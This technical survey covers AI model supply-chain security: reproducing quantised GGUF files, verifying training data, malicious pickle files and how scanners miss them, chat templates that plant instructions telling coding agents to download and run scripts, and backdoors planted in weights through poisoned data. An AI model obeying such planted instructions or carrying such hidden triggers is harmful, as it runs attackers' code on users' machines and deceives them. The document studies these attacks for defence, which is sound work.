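The overheads are not comparable, because Atlas's includes work during training and AIBoMGen's covers only the writing of the inventory afterwards.

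Nathanson and colleagues also compared their fields with the two standard formats and reported strong overlap with SPDX 3.0 and very little with CycloneDX 1.6. Their table only weakly supports this, since SPDX covers nine of the 26 fields compared and CycloneDX covers seven, including the hash of each file, which the table marks as absent from SPDX. Neither format had a place for the results of loading tests or behavioural probes.

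### Why a signature does not cover a quantised copy

GGUF, the file format of the program llama.cpp, is often used to run quantised language models on ordinary computers. The conversion program divides the weights into blocks and stores each block as small whole numbers plus a scale. With a scale of 0.1, for example, a weight of 0.31 becomes 3, which llama.cpp later reads as 0.30.

The developer's signature does not cover the converted file, which often comes from someone else. Whoever converted it could sign it, but a dishonest converter could also sign a tampered copy. To verify that the copy was made from the original, someone has to repeat the conversion and check that it produces the same file.

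Liu and Tsai describe the conversion as

*Q* = *T*(*W*, *θ*, *C*, *M*; *E*).

Here *Q* is the converted file and *W* is the full-precision weights. The recipe *θ* sets the precision of each part of the model. *C* is a calibration file with statistics on which weights matter most, and *M* is everything else in the package, such as the tokenizer. *E* is the environment, which includes the version of the conversion program, the compiler that built it and the type of processor. Anyone who wants to reproduce *Q* exactly needs the other five.

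They then define the Independent Verifiability Rate:

IVR = (files that an outsider can reproduce bit for bit) ÷ (files examined).

In August 2026, researchers took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, dropped two that had no suitable file, and examined one file from each of the other 198. To count as verifiable, a repository had to disclose the source weights, any calibration file, the version of the conversion program and the build environment. None of the 198 met this standard.

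The main reason is that GGUF has no field for the build environment, so no publisher could have passed based on the file's own records alone. Liu and Tsai also searched publishers' descriptions of their models. Nineteen named the version of llama.cpp, but none gave the compiler or the type of processor used for the conversion. Of the repositories, 148 lacked only the record of version and environment. That count includes repositories whose source weights are available from the original developer's page, and it falls to 111 if the repository itself has to supply them.

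The zero therefore measures what publishers disclose. Liu and Tsai showed that a file can fail the test even though someone who guesses the missing settings can reproduce it perfectly.

### Reproducing the files

The researchers chose four repositories from one publisher, all containing versions of the Qwen language model, and tried to reproduce a 4-bit and an 8-bit file from each. They reproduced one of the eight files using only the information in the publisher's descriptions. After they supplied two settings that the descriptions omitted, they reproduced seven on an ordinary PC processor (x86) and five on an ARM processor.

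One omitted setting was the recipe, which specifies the precision used for each part of the model. The description of a 4-bit file gives only the name of a standard preset, but this publisher had kept some parts of the model at higher precision. A verifier can read the actual choices in the header of the published file. Liu and Tsai tested all 23 available versions of the smallest model and reproduced every one with the recipe, but none from the preset's name alone.

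The other setting controls how the compiler handles arithmetic. A processor can calculate *a* × *b* + *c* in two steps, rounding after each, or in one step with a single rounding. Suppose it keeps three significant digits, *a* and *b* are both 1.01, and *c* is −1.02. In two steps, the product 1.0201 rounds to 1.02 and the answer is 0. In one step, the answer is 0.0001. The converter tries several scales for each block and keeps the best one. When two scales are nearly tied, even a tiny rounding difference can change which one it keeps, and therefore which numbers it stores.

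Switching off the one-step method made the results for all four file types tested identical on both kinds of processor. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 10.744 to 10.750, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A proposal to switch the method off by default in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

The eighth file came from an older version of the program, which adapts itself to the exact processor of the machine that builds it. None of Liu and Tsai's six builds matched it. The two extra failures on ARM were harmless, since the files differed only in how they stored blocks of zeros.

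The result of seven out of eight can't be generalized to all GGUF files, because all eight came from one publisher that discloses more than most, and the tests covered only conversion on ordinary processors. Another test succeeded with an IBM Granite model, but the same publisher had converted that model too. The results do show that a few missing settings, most of them easy to record, caused most of the failures.

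The calibration file is harder to replace. Liu and Tsai recalculated one from the same text and model, and none of its 186 sets of values matched the published ones exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.005%, but using the new file changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors, the arrays that hold its weights. A publisher therefore has to supply the original calibration file and its hash.

Liu and Tsai found that an attacker could hide many changes if a verifier, unable to match the file exactly, accepted small differences as rounding. A verifier who did not know the environment would have to tolerate changes to about 0.2% of the weights, or some two million in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Small edits to the numbers for a single word were enough to make the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and the researchers' statistical tests did not detect the change.

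They propose that whoever converts a model sign a list of all five inputs. Independent rebuilders would repeat the conversion and publish the results in a public log, so that ordinary users don't have to repeat it themselves. This would catch a dishonest converter, but not a developer who designs the original weights to misbehave only after quantisation, because an honest rebuild would reproduce the bad behaviour.

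### How many random checks are enough

Rebuilding a whole file takes time, so a verifier might check only some randomly chosen blocks. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues used such checks in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession* to test, without downloading all of a customer's data, whether a remote server still held it.

If an attacker has altered a fraction *f* of the blocks, one random check misses the tampering with probability 1 − *f*. All of *k* independent checks miss it with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*, so the chance of finding it is

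*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

For *f* = 0.1%, about 3,000 checks give a 95% chance. The number of blocks in the file hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the number of checks.

The formula assumes that the verifier picks each block independently and at random, and the attacker cannot predict the choice. Checking 30 runs of 100 neighbouring blocks is also 3,000 checks, but if all the altered blocks sit together, the chance of finding them is only about 3%. The formula also assumes that checking an altered block always reveals the alteration, which requires exact reproduction.

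Random checks work badly against an attacker who changes very little of a model file. Liu and Tsai estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model has about 27 million blocks. If 100 of them have been altered, a verifier needs roughly 810,000 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one has been altered, the verifier has to check 95% of the file for the same chance. They therefore recommend rebuilding the whole file wherever exact reproduction is possible.

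### Proving what data a model was trained on

In 2023 several researchers proposed checking a training run by repeating parts of it. They built on proof-of-learning, a 2021 method in which a developer regularly saves copies of the weights (checkpoints) and the data used between them. A verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and compares the results. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed using this method to enforce rules on large training runs. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposed that a public data trust use it to confirm that a developer had trained only on the trust's data.

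A dishonest developer can invent a training history, for instance by choosing starting weights that are already close to the finished model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) makes this harder by calculating the random seed from the hashes of all the training data. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing one bit of the dataset changes the whole training run.

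They also found a cheap test for false checkpoints. A language model does unusually well on text that it has just seen, and the effect fades as training continues. For a piece of text *d* and a checkpoint *W*, they measured

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on unseen text − loss on *d*,

where the loss is the model's prediction error. If the history is genuine, *M* should peak at the first checkpoint after the developer claims to have used *d*. Testing 1% of the data added only 1.3% to the computing cost of the run, not counting any repeated training.

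In experiments with GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, these methods detected training histories spliced together from two runs, checkpoints made by averaging others, and the omission of data a developer claimed to have used. Secret additions were harder to find. The memory test cannot detect text the verifier does not know about, and repeating the training helps only if the verifier picks the segment containing the addition. Choi and colleagues acknowledged that their method could miss small additions and planted backdoors. It also required the developer to hand over its data and weights, and it did not work for reinforcement learning, where the data is not known in advance.

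Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the handover by letting a developer prove a statement about a calculation without revealing the private data behind it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single answer from a model because it takes far more computation, each step depends on the last, and many steps involve randomness. One 2025 system took just under a second to prove each update of a model with only 10 million parameters.

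Some newer proofs require less computation because they prove less. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that cover every training step from proofs that a finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor. The computation needed for the second kind does not depend on how long training took. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves a statement about the model's architecture, its committed weights and its score on given test text. Such a proof can show that the model performs as claimed, but not what other data the developer used.

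In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) returned to repeating parts of the training, but did so during the run. Their system keeps a signed record of every update, with a hash of the data and a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after. It repeats a random 1% of the updates and checks that the results match. For a model with 2 billion parameters, training with the system took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The system detected secretly added data much more reliably than the method of Choi and colleagues.

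In those tests, Liu and Sharma spread the added data evenly over the run. The spot-check formula suggests that concentrating it would help an attacker. If 300 updates are false, repeating a random 1% of all updates gives a 95% chance of catching at least one false update. A developer who put all the secret data into ten updates would go undetected about nine times in ten.

The practical version also relies on a scrambled program that runs on the developer's machine and signs the records. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot alter the program, imitate it or extract its code. A developer who did any of these could sign a false history, and the auditor would have no separate hardware evidence to expose it.

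## Loading model files without running hidden code

Signatures and training records help a user find out where a model came from, but a downloaded file can still run malicious code as soon as a program opens it. The main risk is pickle, a Python format that can run code as it loads. Developers can avoid the format, load pickle files with a program that permits only approved functions, or scan the files before loading them. These defences mostly cover the files that hold the model's weights, while several attacks in 2026 used the scripts and templates distributed with the weights.

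### Why a pickle file can run code

Pickle can save almost any Python object because it stores the object's data along with instructions for rebuilding it. A pickle file is therefore a small program. To load it, Python runs the instructions one at a time, keeps intermediate results on a stack, and returns whatever is on top of the stack at the end.

Most instructions create ordinary values such as numbers and lists. Others import a function by name from any installed Python library, or call an imported function with arguments stored in the file. For example, a harmless file rebuilds a tensor by importing a function that makes tensors and calling it with the size and location of the values. A malicious file can use the same instructions to import the function that passes commands to the operating system and call it with the attacker's command.

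The rest of the file can hold a working model, so nothing may seem wrong after the command has run. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *PICKLEBALL* that warnings about the danger go back to 2011. PyTorch still made pickle its official format in 2018, which, according to Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, effectively set the industry standard.

Malicious pickle files have been found on Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two that apparently went unnoticed for more than eight months. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) reports another from March 2026, which was presented as a well-known language model. It had no real weights, only a 10.2 KB pickle file that opened a connection letting the attacker control the victim's machine. It was downloaded 108 times in three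 days, according to the hub's count. None of the hub's scanners had flagged the file, though some had not yet scanned it.

### Formats that hold only data

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a safer way to store weights. A safetensors file starts with a header that lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position in the file, and the rest of the file is numbers. The loading program reads the header and copies the numbers into memory. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so an attacker would need to find a bug in the loading program to run code.

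The security company Trail of Bits looked for such bugs in a 2023 audit that Hugging Face commissioned with two other AI organisations. It found no flaw that would let a file run code, but it did find imprecise wording in the format's specification and some missing checks on malformed files, which the developers fixed. GGUF, a format introduced in August 2023, also stores weights as plain data.

Pickle has been slow to disappear. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found that 44.9% contained pickle files. Repositories with only pickle files had more than 400 million downloads a month. Those with both pickle and safetensors files had 1.7 billion, although some of those users may never open the pickle file.

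The share is much lower among new models. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found pickle in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 equally popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Kellas and colleagues counted popular repositories of any age, so the two surveys don't show a fall from 45% to 9%. Publishers seem to be moving to other formats while their older files remain in use. Still, one of the new pickle files, from OpenAI, was downloaded 7.2 million times a month. People who fine-tune a model that came as safetensors sometimes add their own pickle file, for instance to record the training settings.

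### Restricted loaders

A restricted loader runs the instructions in a pickle file but imports only functions on an approved list. PyTorch has included one, the weights-only unpickler, since 2022 and has used it by default since version 2.6.

The list of functions that PyTorch's restricted loader allows covers what PyTorch's own models need, but many other models need more. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and in 219 of them (15.4%) at least one file needed a function that was not on the list. Those 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in one month. One popular model, which finds names in English text, belongs to a library called flair. Because flair's models need unlisted functions, the library turns the restricted loader off, and anybody who loads a model through flair loses the protection, perhaps without knowing it. Hugging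 Face's scanner also warns about this model, and establishing that it was harmless took a manual review of the file and of flair's source code.

PickleBall, built by Kellas and colleagues, generates a separate list of approved classes and functions for each library. A model saved with flair, for example, is an object of a class defined in flair's source code, which shows most of what the object can contain. PickleBall starts from the model's class. If the class has its own function for rebuilding an object, PickleBall approves that function and examines the types of its arguments. Otherwise, it approves the class and examines its subclasses and the types of its attributes. It repeats this for every new class it finds.

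PickleBall produces a list of what a file may import and a shorter list of what it may call. Both lists are longer than necessary. For sentence_transformers, a library of models for comparing texts, PickleBall allowed 1,087 imports and 61 calls, while the models tested used only five imports and two calls. The extra entries did not include functions for running system commands, so the lists still blocked ordinary attacks.

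The lists can also be too short, because Python lets programs add attributes that the source code doesn't declare. So when a file imports something unlisted, PickleBall substitutes an empty stand-in and raises an error only if the program tries to use it. Twelve flair models loaded this way because the program never used the leftover training information they contained.

The test used 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. Of the malicious models, 82 came from earlier searches of Hugging Face and two were the researchers' own. For comparison, the researchers ran PyTorch's loader and two scanners: ModelScan, which inspects files without loading them, and ModelTracer, which loads a file and monitors what it does.

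| Tool | Malicious models stopped (of 84) | Harmless models allowed (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 236 |
| ModelTracer | 44 | 252 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 84 | 157 |
| PickleBall | 84 | 201 |

PickleBall loaded 79.8% of the harmless models, against 62.3% for PyTorch's loader. Nearly all of the gain came from four libraries with 95 models between them. PyTorch's loader rejected all 95, while PickleBall loaded 46. PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to write the lists for a library, and made loading about 2% slower.

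Of the 51 harmless models that PickleBall rejected, 44 belong to the YOLO family, which detects objects in images. Kellas and colleagues say this is because YOLO files refer to the same class by different names, which sounds easy to fix. But Qin and colleagues say these models rely on customised and even potentially harmful functions, such as `getattr`, which fetches any part of an object by name and is also useful to attackers. If so, consistent names would solve only part of the problem.

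PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models, which is encouraging, but the sample was small and none of the models had been designed to defeat it. Even if the 84 had been a random sample of attacks, the true miss rate could be as high as 3.5% at the 95% confidence level. Qin and colleagues inspected one of the 84 and found it harmless, so PickleBall should not have blocked it. Kellas and colleagues accept that an attacker might do damage by combining permitted functions, though they knew of no case.

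PickleBall suits people who load models more than the hubs that host them. Somebody has to specify which library and class to expect, and the researchers first had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand. Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) left PickleBall out of their tests in *ShadowPickle* because a hub with millions of models could not specify the library and class for each one.

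### How scanners decide

A hub can't control how its users load files, so it scans the files. Most scanners list the functions that a pickle file would import and compare the names with a list. ModelScan has a list of forbidden functions, and Fickling has a list of permitted ones. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, has both kinds of list and leaves users to judge functions on neither. *Models Are Codes* (2024) pointed out that a scanner that goes by names does not analyse what the code does, so it can both miss attacks and flag harmless files.

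Scanners also differ in what they flag. Protect AI, a company whose scanner runs on Hugging Face, treats any ability to run code as unsafe, whatever its purpose. Its *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports 352,000 issues in 51,700 models by April 2025, but that number is a poor measure of how many of the models were malicious. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* describes a scanner that first flags files that run code on loading, then checks whether the code is harmful. JFrog warns that either its scanner or Hugging Face's may flag a model that the other passes.

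### Detection and evasion rates since 2025

These scanners did badly when researchers tested them against attacks designed to get past them. Liu and colleagues found 22 ways five widely used AI libraries can end up loading a pickle file, and existing scanners missed 19 of them entirely. They also collected 133 functions that an attacker could misuse. The best of four scanners missed 89% of these functions, and the other three missed nearly all of them.

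Pradhan and colleagues published a larger test in July 2026. They created 3,000 malicious files, 1,000 in each of three classes, and added 3,000 popular models from Hugging Face that they assumed were harmless.

| Tool | Malicious files detected (of 3,000) | Harmless models flagged (of 3,000) |
|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | 3,000 | 2,834 |
| ModelTracer | 2,681 | 0 |
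| PyTorch's restricted loader | 2,039 | 54 |

Fickling detected every malicious model but also flagged 94% of the harmless ones, so its warnings are of little use. ModelTracer did best overall, but it has to load the suspicious file to observe it, which is safe only on an isolated machine. The researchers also uploaded examples to Hugging Face, where only one of the five scanners, the hub's own PickleScan, flagged any of them. It flagged two of the three classes.

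In October 2026, Qin and colleagues studied false alarms by running the scanners on 706 harmless pickle files they had checked by hand. PickleScan flagged 25.4% of the files it could read, and Fickling flagged 99.6%. ModelScan flagged only 4.2% but failed to scan about 30% of the collection.

PickleScan's false-alarm rate was zero in one study and 25.4% in the other, and the choice of files probably explains much of the difference. Pradhan and colleagues had checked that Hugging Face's scanners did not already flag their harmless models. Qin and colleagues used files for which Hugging Face had no valid scan result, plus 21 that it had labelled unsafe. Neither figure is a fair estimate for an average upload. The 21 files were the only ones labelled unsafe among 8,859 recent files with a scan result, and all of them were harmless. Most were YOLO models that use `getattr` for a legitimate purpose.

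DITTO, a scanner built by Qin and colleagues, is designed to check how a file uses a function, not just whether the function's name appears. It works through the pickle instructions without executing the dangerous ones and records what each would have done. It then discards the routine steps, which for one malicious model reduced 258 recorded steps to two: an import of a function that runs text as code, and a call to that function. A language model classifies the remaining steps as either the rebuilding of a model or an attack.

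In three runs on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, DITTO caught every attack and raised false alarms on 0.7% of the harmless files. The older scanners all did much worse on the same files. But the team assembled the collection itself, using attacks it already knew about, and every scanner in these studies looked better before someone tried to evade it.

### What the results imply for PyTorch's restricted loader

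PyTorch's loader missed 961 of the 3,000 malicious files in the July 2026 test, all from a single class of 1,000. Attacks in this class work only if the victim also installs a tampered Python package. Both the loader and PickleBall rely on the software around them being sound. An attacker who can persuade someone to install a tampered package can often run code on the machine without a model file. The result is a good reason to be careful with packages listed in a model's instructions, but it doesn't show that a pickle file alone can defeat the loader.

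The loader flagged all 2,000 files in the other two classes. It also flagged all 67 examples of older attacks that Pradhan and colleagues tried, 61 of which came from the work of Liu and colleagues. However, PyTorch disclosed in April 2025 that in versions up to 2.5.1 a crafted file could run code even with the restricted loader on, and told users to upgrade to version 2.6.

On this evidence, an up-to-date restricted loader protects better than any of the older scanners, as long as it stays on. Pradhan and colleagues note that the attacks in the two classes it caught would work on anyone who had switched it off, as some legitimate models require users to do.

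Developers often switch off protections against hidden code in model files. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched public code on GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's database had flagged. They found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in more than 5,000 projects. The recurring patterns of code around those names showed no sign that developers verified a model's origin or cleaned the file before loading it. Many developers disabled a safeguard or relied on a library's permissive defaults.

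Most of these models are probably harmless, given how Protect AI defines an issue. One is a sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads. Its popularity is still a risk, because projects that load it with the protections off would also run any code an attacker put in its place.

### Code and settings outside the weights

A model in safetensors format can still come with Python code, for instance because its design is new and the standard libraries don't support it. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs such code only if the user sets the `trust_remote_code` option, and the format of the weights then no longer offers any protection. Malicious configuration files can also cause code to run during loading, even though the model file is unchanged, according to research cited by Nguyen and colleagues. Datasets are another route, and an attacker used a malicious one in the July 2026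 intrusion at Hugging Face.

Sometimes attackers ask users to run a malicious program. On 7 May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which imitated an OpenAI release and copied its description almost word for word. A script called loader.py downloaded a program that steals passwords and other secrets from Windows computers, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports that the attackers instructed users to run the script themselves.

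The repository reached the top of the hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thought the attackers had almost certainly inflated these numbers to make the repository look trustworthy, so the numbers don't show how many people ran the script. The Hacker News (2026) lists six more repositories with a similar loader. A restricted loader would not have helped, because the victims started the malicious program before any weights were loaded. Requiring a signature from OpenAI would have protected users, but only by rejecting everything OpenAI had not signed.

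### Chat templates and the November 2026 scan

A language model receives a conversation as one continuous piece of text. A short script called the chat template assembles this text and adds markers to show where each message begins and who wrote it. GGUF files for chat models normally include a chat template. Templates can contain conditions, so a template can insert an extra instruction whenever the user's message includes a certain word, and the user sees only the model's reply.

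Pillar Security (2025) described this attack in July 2025, after telling Hugging Face and LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer, about it in June. Both indicated in their replies that they did not consider it a flaw in their platforms and that users were responsible for vetting models. *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) extended the work to 18 models and four of the programs that run them. The effect resembles behaviour planted in the weights, but the attacker needs no access to training and only has to edit some text.

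By November 2026 attackers were using the method. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads in total.

Two of the five came from an account called Mir2k. Their GGUF files had a Windows remote-control program attached after the last tensor, in a part of the file that the software that runs models does not read. The chat templates were clean at first, but on 26 November, days after the upload, the attacker replaced them with ones that made the model start each answer with a command. Pasting the command into a Windows terminal would unpack and start the hidden program. Checking the templates on the day of upload would have found nothing, so a hub has to scan again whenever a file changes.

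The other three repositories, from an account called timdedid, targeted coding agents. When the user's message contained a common phrase, the template gave the agent an instruction to download and run a script. This could work only if the agent had permission to run commands.

ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) notes that loading any of these files does nothing by itself, because a person or an agent has to run the command. The "victims" in Düzgün's title are therefore downloads, and the number of infected computers is unknown. Most of the Mir2k downloads may be copies from before 26 November, which contain the hidden program but not the template that triggers it. Neither antivirus programs nor pickle scanners flagged the files, though the pickle scanners were not expected to, since GGUF files contain no pickle instructions.

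*Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) confirmed that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. One of the models was still available that day from Ollama, another service for downloading models, where it had 173 downloads. Cornelißen identified it without downloading it by comparing the hash listed on Ollama with that of the malicious file, a method that finds only exact copies.

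Düzgün also released a tool that checks GGUF templates, looks for data after the last tensor, and can rebuild a clean file with the same weights. A publisher's signature on the original file would not cover the rebuilt one.

### False alarms when malicious files are rare

Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that the November scan covered 226,310 repositories with GGUF files. Only five of them are known to be malicious, so even an accurate scanner would produce mostly false alarms.

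Suppose a scanner detects a fraction *d* of the *M* malicious repositories and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the *B* harmless ones. The share of its alarms that are real is

*dM* ÷ (*dM* + *fB*).

A scanner that finds all five (*d* = 1) and wrongly flags one harmless repository in a thousand (*f* = 0.1%) would raise about 226 false alarms and five real ones, so only 2.2% of its alarms would be real. The table gives the same calculation for other false-positive rates. The two highest rates are those Qin and colleagues measured for DITTO and PickleScan. Both scanners read pickle files, not GGUF, so these rates are only examples.

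| False-positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 2 | 69% |
| 0.1% | 226 | 2.2% |
| 0.7% | 1,584 | 0.3% |
| 25.4% | 57,481 | 0.009% |

For at least half its alarms to be real, the scanner would have to flag no more than about one in 45,000 harmless repositories. None of the tests described above used enough harmless files to measure a rate that low.

Whether 226 false alarms are too many depends on who has to deal with them. If a specialist needs ten minutes for each, a hub can review them all in about 38 hours, which is little work for a check of every GGUF repository it has. At PickleScan's false-alarm rate, the same review would take more than 9,500 hours. Passing the warnings on to users is worse, because users will soon learn to ignore warnings that are wrong 98% of the time.

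A hub can also focus its scanning on repositories where attacks are more likely. All five malicious repositories offered "uncensored" models, which are versions that refuse fewer requests. If a hub could narrow the search to 1,000 repositories that included all five, the scanner with a 0.1% false-positive rate would raise about one false alarm. Attackers would presumably notice and start offering other kinds of models.

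Five is a lower bound on the number of malicious repositories. The scan covered only what was public on one day, so it missed the fake OpenAI repository and the March pickle file, which Hugging Face had already removed. It also could not detect behaviour planted in the weights, because it examined the files without running the models. If there were 50 malicious GGUF repositories and the scanner found them all, 18% of its alarms would be correct instead of 2.2%.

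Some malicious repositories contain no harmful model file for a scanner to find. Days after the scan, JFrog uncovered a campaign that had created at least 3,501 demonstration pages and 201 model repositories on Hugging Face, some of them empty. According to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*, the pages sent visitors through GitHub to another website, where the attackers persuaded them to install a program that stole their passwords.

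## Testing weights for planted behaviour

A model can have a valid signature and pass a malware scan and still contain a backdoor, because the planted behaviour can lie entirely in the weights, which contain no code for a scanner to find. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) therefore treats malware scanning as a first line of defence and planted behaviour as a separate, subtler problem.

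*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a simple example of planted behaviour. Khilar trained small language models to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggested a wrong answer. In some training examples, however, the question began with "Quartz ledger:" and the answer agreed with the user's suggestion. The finished model answers "Lima" to the ordinary question, but it agrees with a user who suggests "Quito" if the question begins with the trigger phrase. Its accuracy on ordinary questions stays at about 88%, so normal testing would not reveal the planted behaviour.

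### Poisoned data that looks harmless

Attackers can edit weights directly, but most research concerns data poisoning, in which the attacker adds examples like Khilar's to the training data. The attacker may need very few examples. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, however much clean data the models were also trained on.

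A developer might therefore test each dataset before using it, for instance by training a trial model on it. Clarke and colleagues showed how this can fail. They told Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model trained on them alone never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned another name or none.

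Longer training does not explain this result. The poisoned lists alone still had no effect when the model trained on them for as many steps as it did on the mixture. Twenty times as many poisoned lists produced German in at most 4% of answers.

The probable reason is that Michael's name and the number task always occur together in the poisoned lists, so training mostly links German to the task. The clean lists contain the same task without the name or the German influence, which leaves the name as the better explanation. In Clarke and colleagues' simplified model, the strength of the backdoor is

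*L* = 1 ÷ (1 + *c*/*p* + *c*/(*a* + *qn*)).

Here *p* and *n* are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* set how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give *L* = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 0.76. Unrelated clean data (*q* = 0) should have no effect, and general instruction data indeed produced no German answers.

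The effect was weaker for harmful behaviour. The researchers trained the model on examples of cheating at tasks, each with a system prompt that asked for it. Under that prompt, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When only a fifth of the examples involved cheating and the rest were clean, the figure rose to 15.7%. All the language-model experiments involved fine-tuning small models, so nobody yet knows whether the effect occurs when a developer trains a large model from scratch. Still, a developer could approve every dataset separately and end up with a backdoored model. An accurate training record would not reveal the problem, so somebody has to test the finished weights.

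### Four ways to look for a backdoor

| Method | What the tester supplies | Access needed | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger reconstruction | Usually some harmless prompts | Weights, or in some cases only output probabilities | A likely trigger, or the text it produces |
| Inspecting activations | Prompts that do and do not set off the behaviour | Weights, with the model running | A score for each prompt |
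| Comparison with a trusted relative | A clean related model and some ordinary data or fine-tunes | Weights | A ranking of suspicious words or prompts |
| Behavioural testing | Test prompts | Queries only | Examples of bad behaviour |

Trigger reconstruction works backwards from a suspicious output to the input that triggers it. The tester starts with an arbitrary input, uses the weights to calculate which small change would make the output more likely, applies it, and repeats these steps many times. If the search succeeds, the tester can confirm the trigger by running the model on it.

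Searching for the trigger is difficult with language models because the tester doesn't know which output it should produce. BAIT, a detector that Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, searches for the attacker's text instead. A model that has learned to produce a fixed sentence will usually complete it when given the first word, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore adds each token (a word or part of a word) in the vocabulary to a set of harmless prompts and measures how predictable the continuation is. If the same sentence keeps following unrelated prompts, somebody probably planted it. BAIT needs only output probabilities, and its developers also tried it on three closed OpenAI models.

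*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner, built at Microsoft, that exploits backdoored models' tendency to memorise their poisoned examples. The scanner gets the model to reproduce pieces of its training data, then tests possible triggers from that text. The Hacker News reports two signs of a real trigger: the model attends to it almost in isolation, and the model's output becomes much less random.

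Activations are the numbers that each layer of a model computes as it processes a prompt. To build a simple detector, a tester separately averages the activations for prompts that set off the backdoor and for prompts that do not, then subtracts one average from the other. The detector scores a new prompt by multiplying its activations by this difference, number by number, and adding up the results. Reese and colleagues report that such detectors separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly when the planted text came straight after the trigger, and less well when it could come later.

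Those detectors were trained on prompts that contained the trigger, which a tester normally doesn't have. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites work that used general pairs of contrasting prompts instead, with similarly high accuracy. The resulting detector still responds only when a triggering prompt arrives, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to approving one beforehand. It may not help with repairing the model either. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly in models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, but these features did not necessarily control the behaviour.

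Many published models are fine-tuned versions of well-known ones, so a suspect model can often be compared with a trusted relative. Without having to run the suspect model, Khilar subtracts the original weights from the suspect model's and calculates how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Harmless fine-tuning also amplifies certain tokens, so Khilar measures how far each token's score lies from the average for about five clean fine-tunes. In the Peru example, "ledger" ranked first of 49,152 tokens.

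In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) run the suspect model and train a trusted model to imitate its activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The trusted model learns the normal behaviour but not the hidden behaviour, because ordinary prompts do not trigger it. The tester then runs both models on a wide range of other prompts and examines those where they differ most. A prompt only has to come close to the trigger to reveal a difference. One test model had a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Prompts close to that trigger scored 3.7 standard deviations above the benign average, and the trigger itself scored 204.

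Behavioural testing needs the least access, since the tester only sends prompts and examines the answers. But it finds a backdoor only if a prompt happens to trigger it. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possible three-token triggers, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take about four years.

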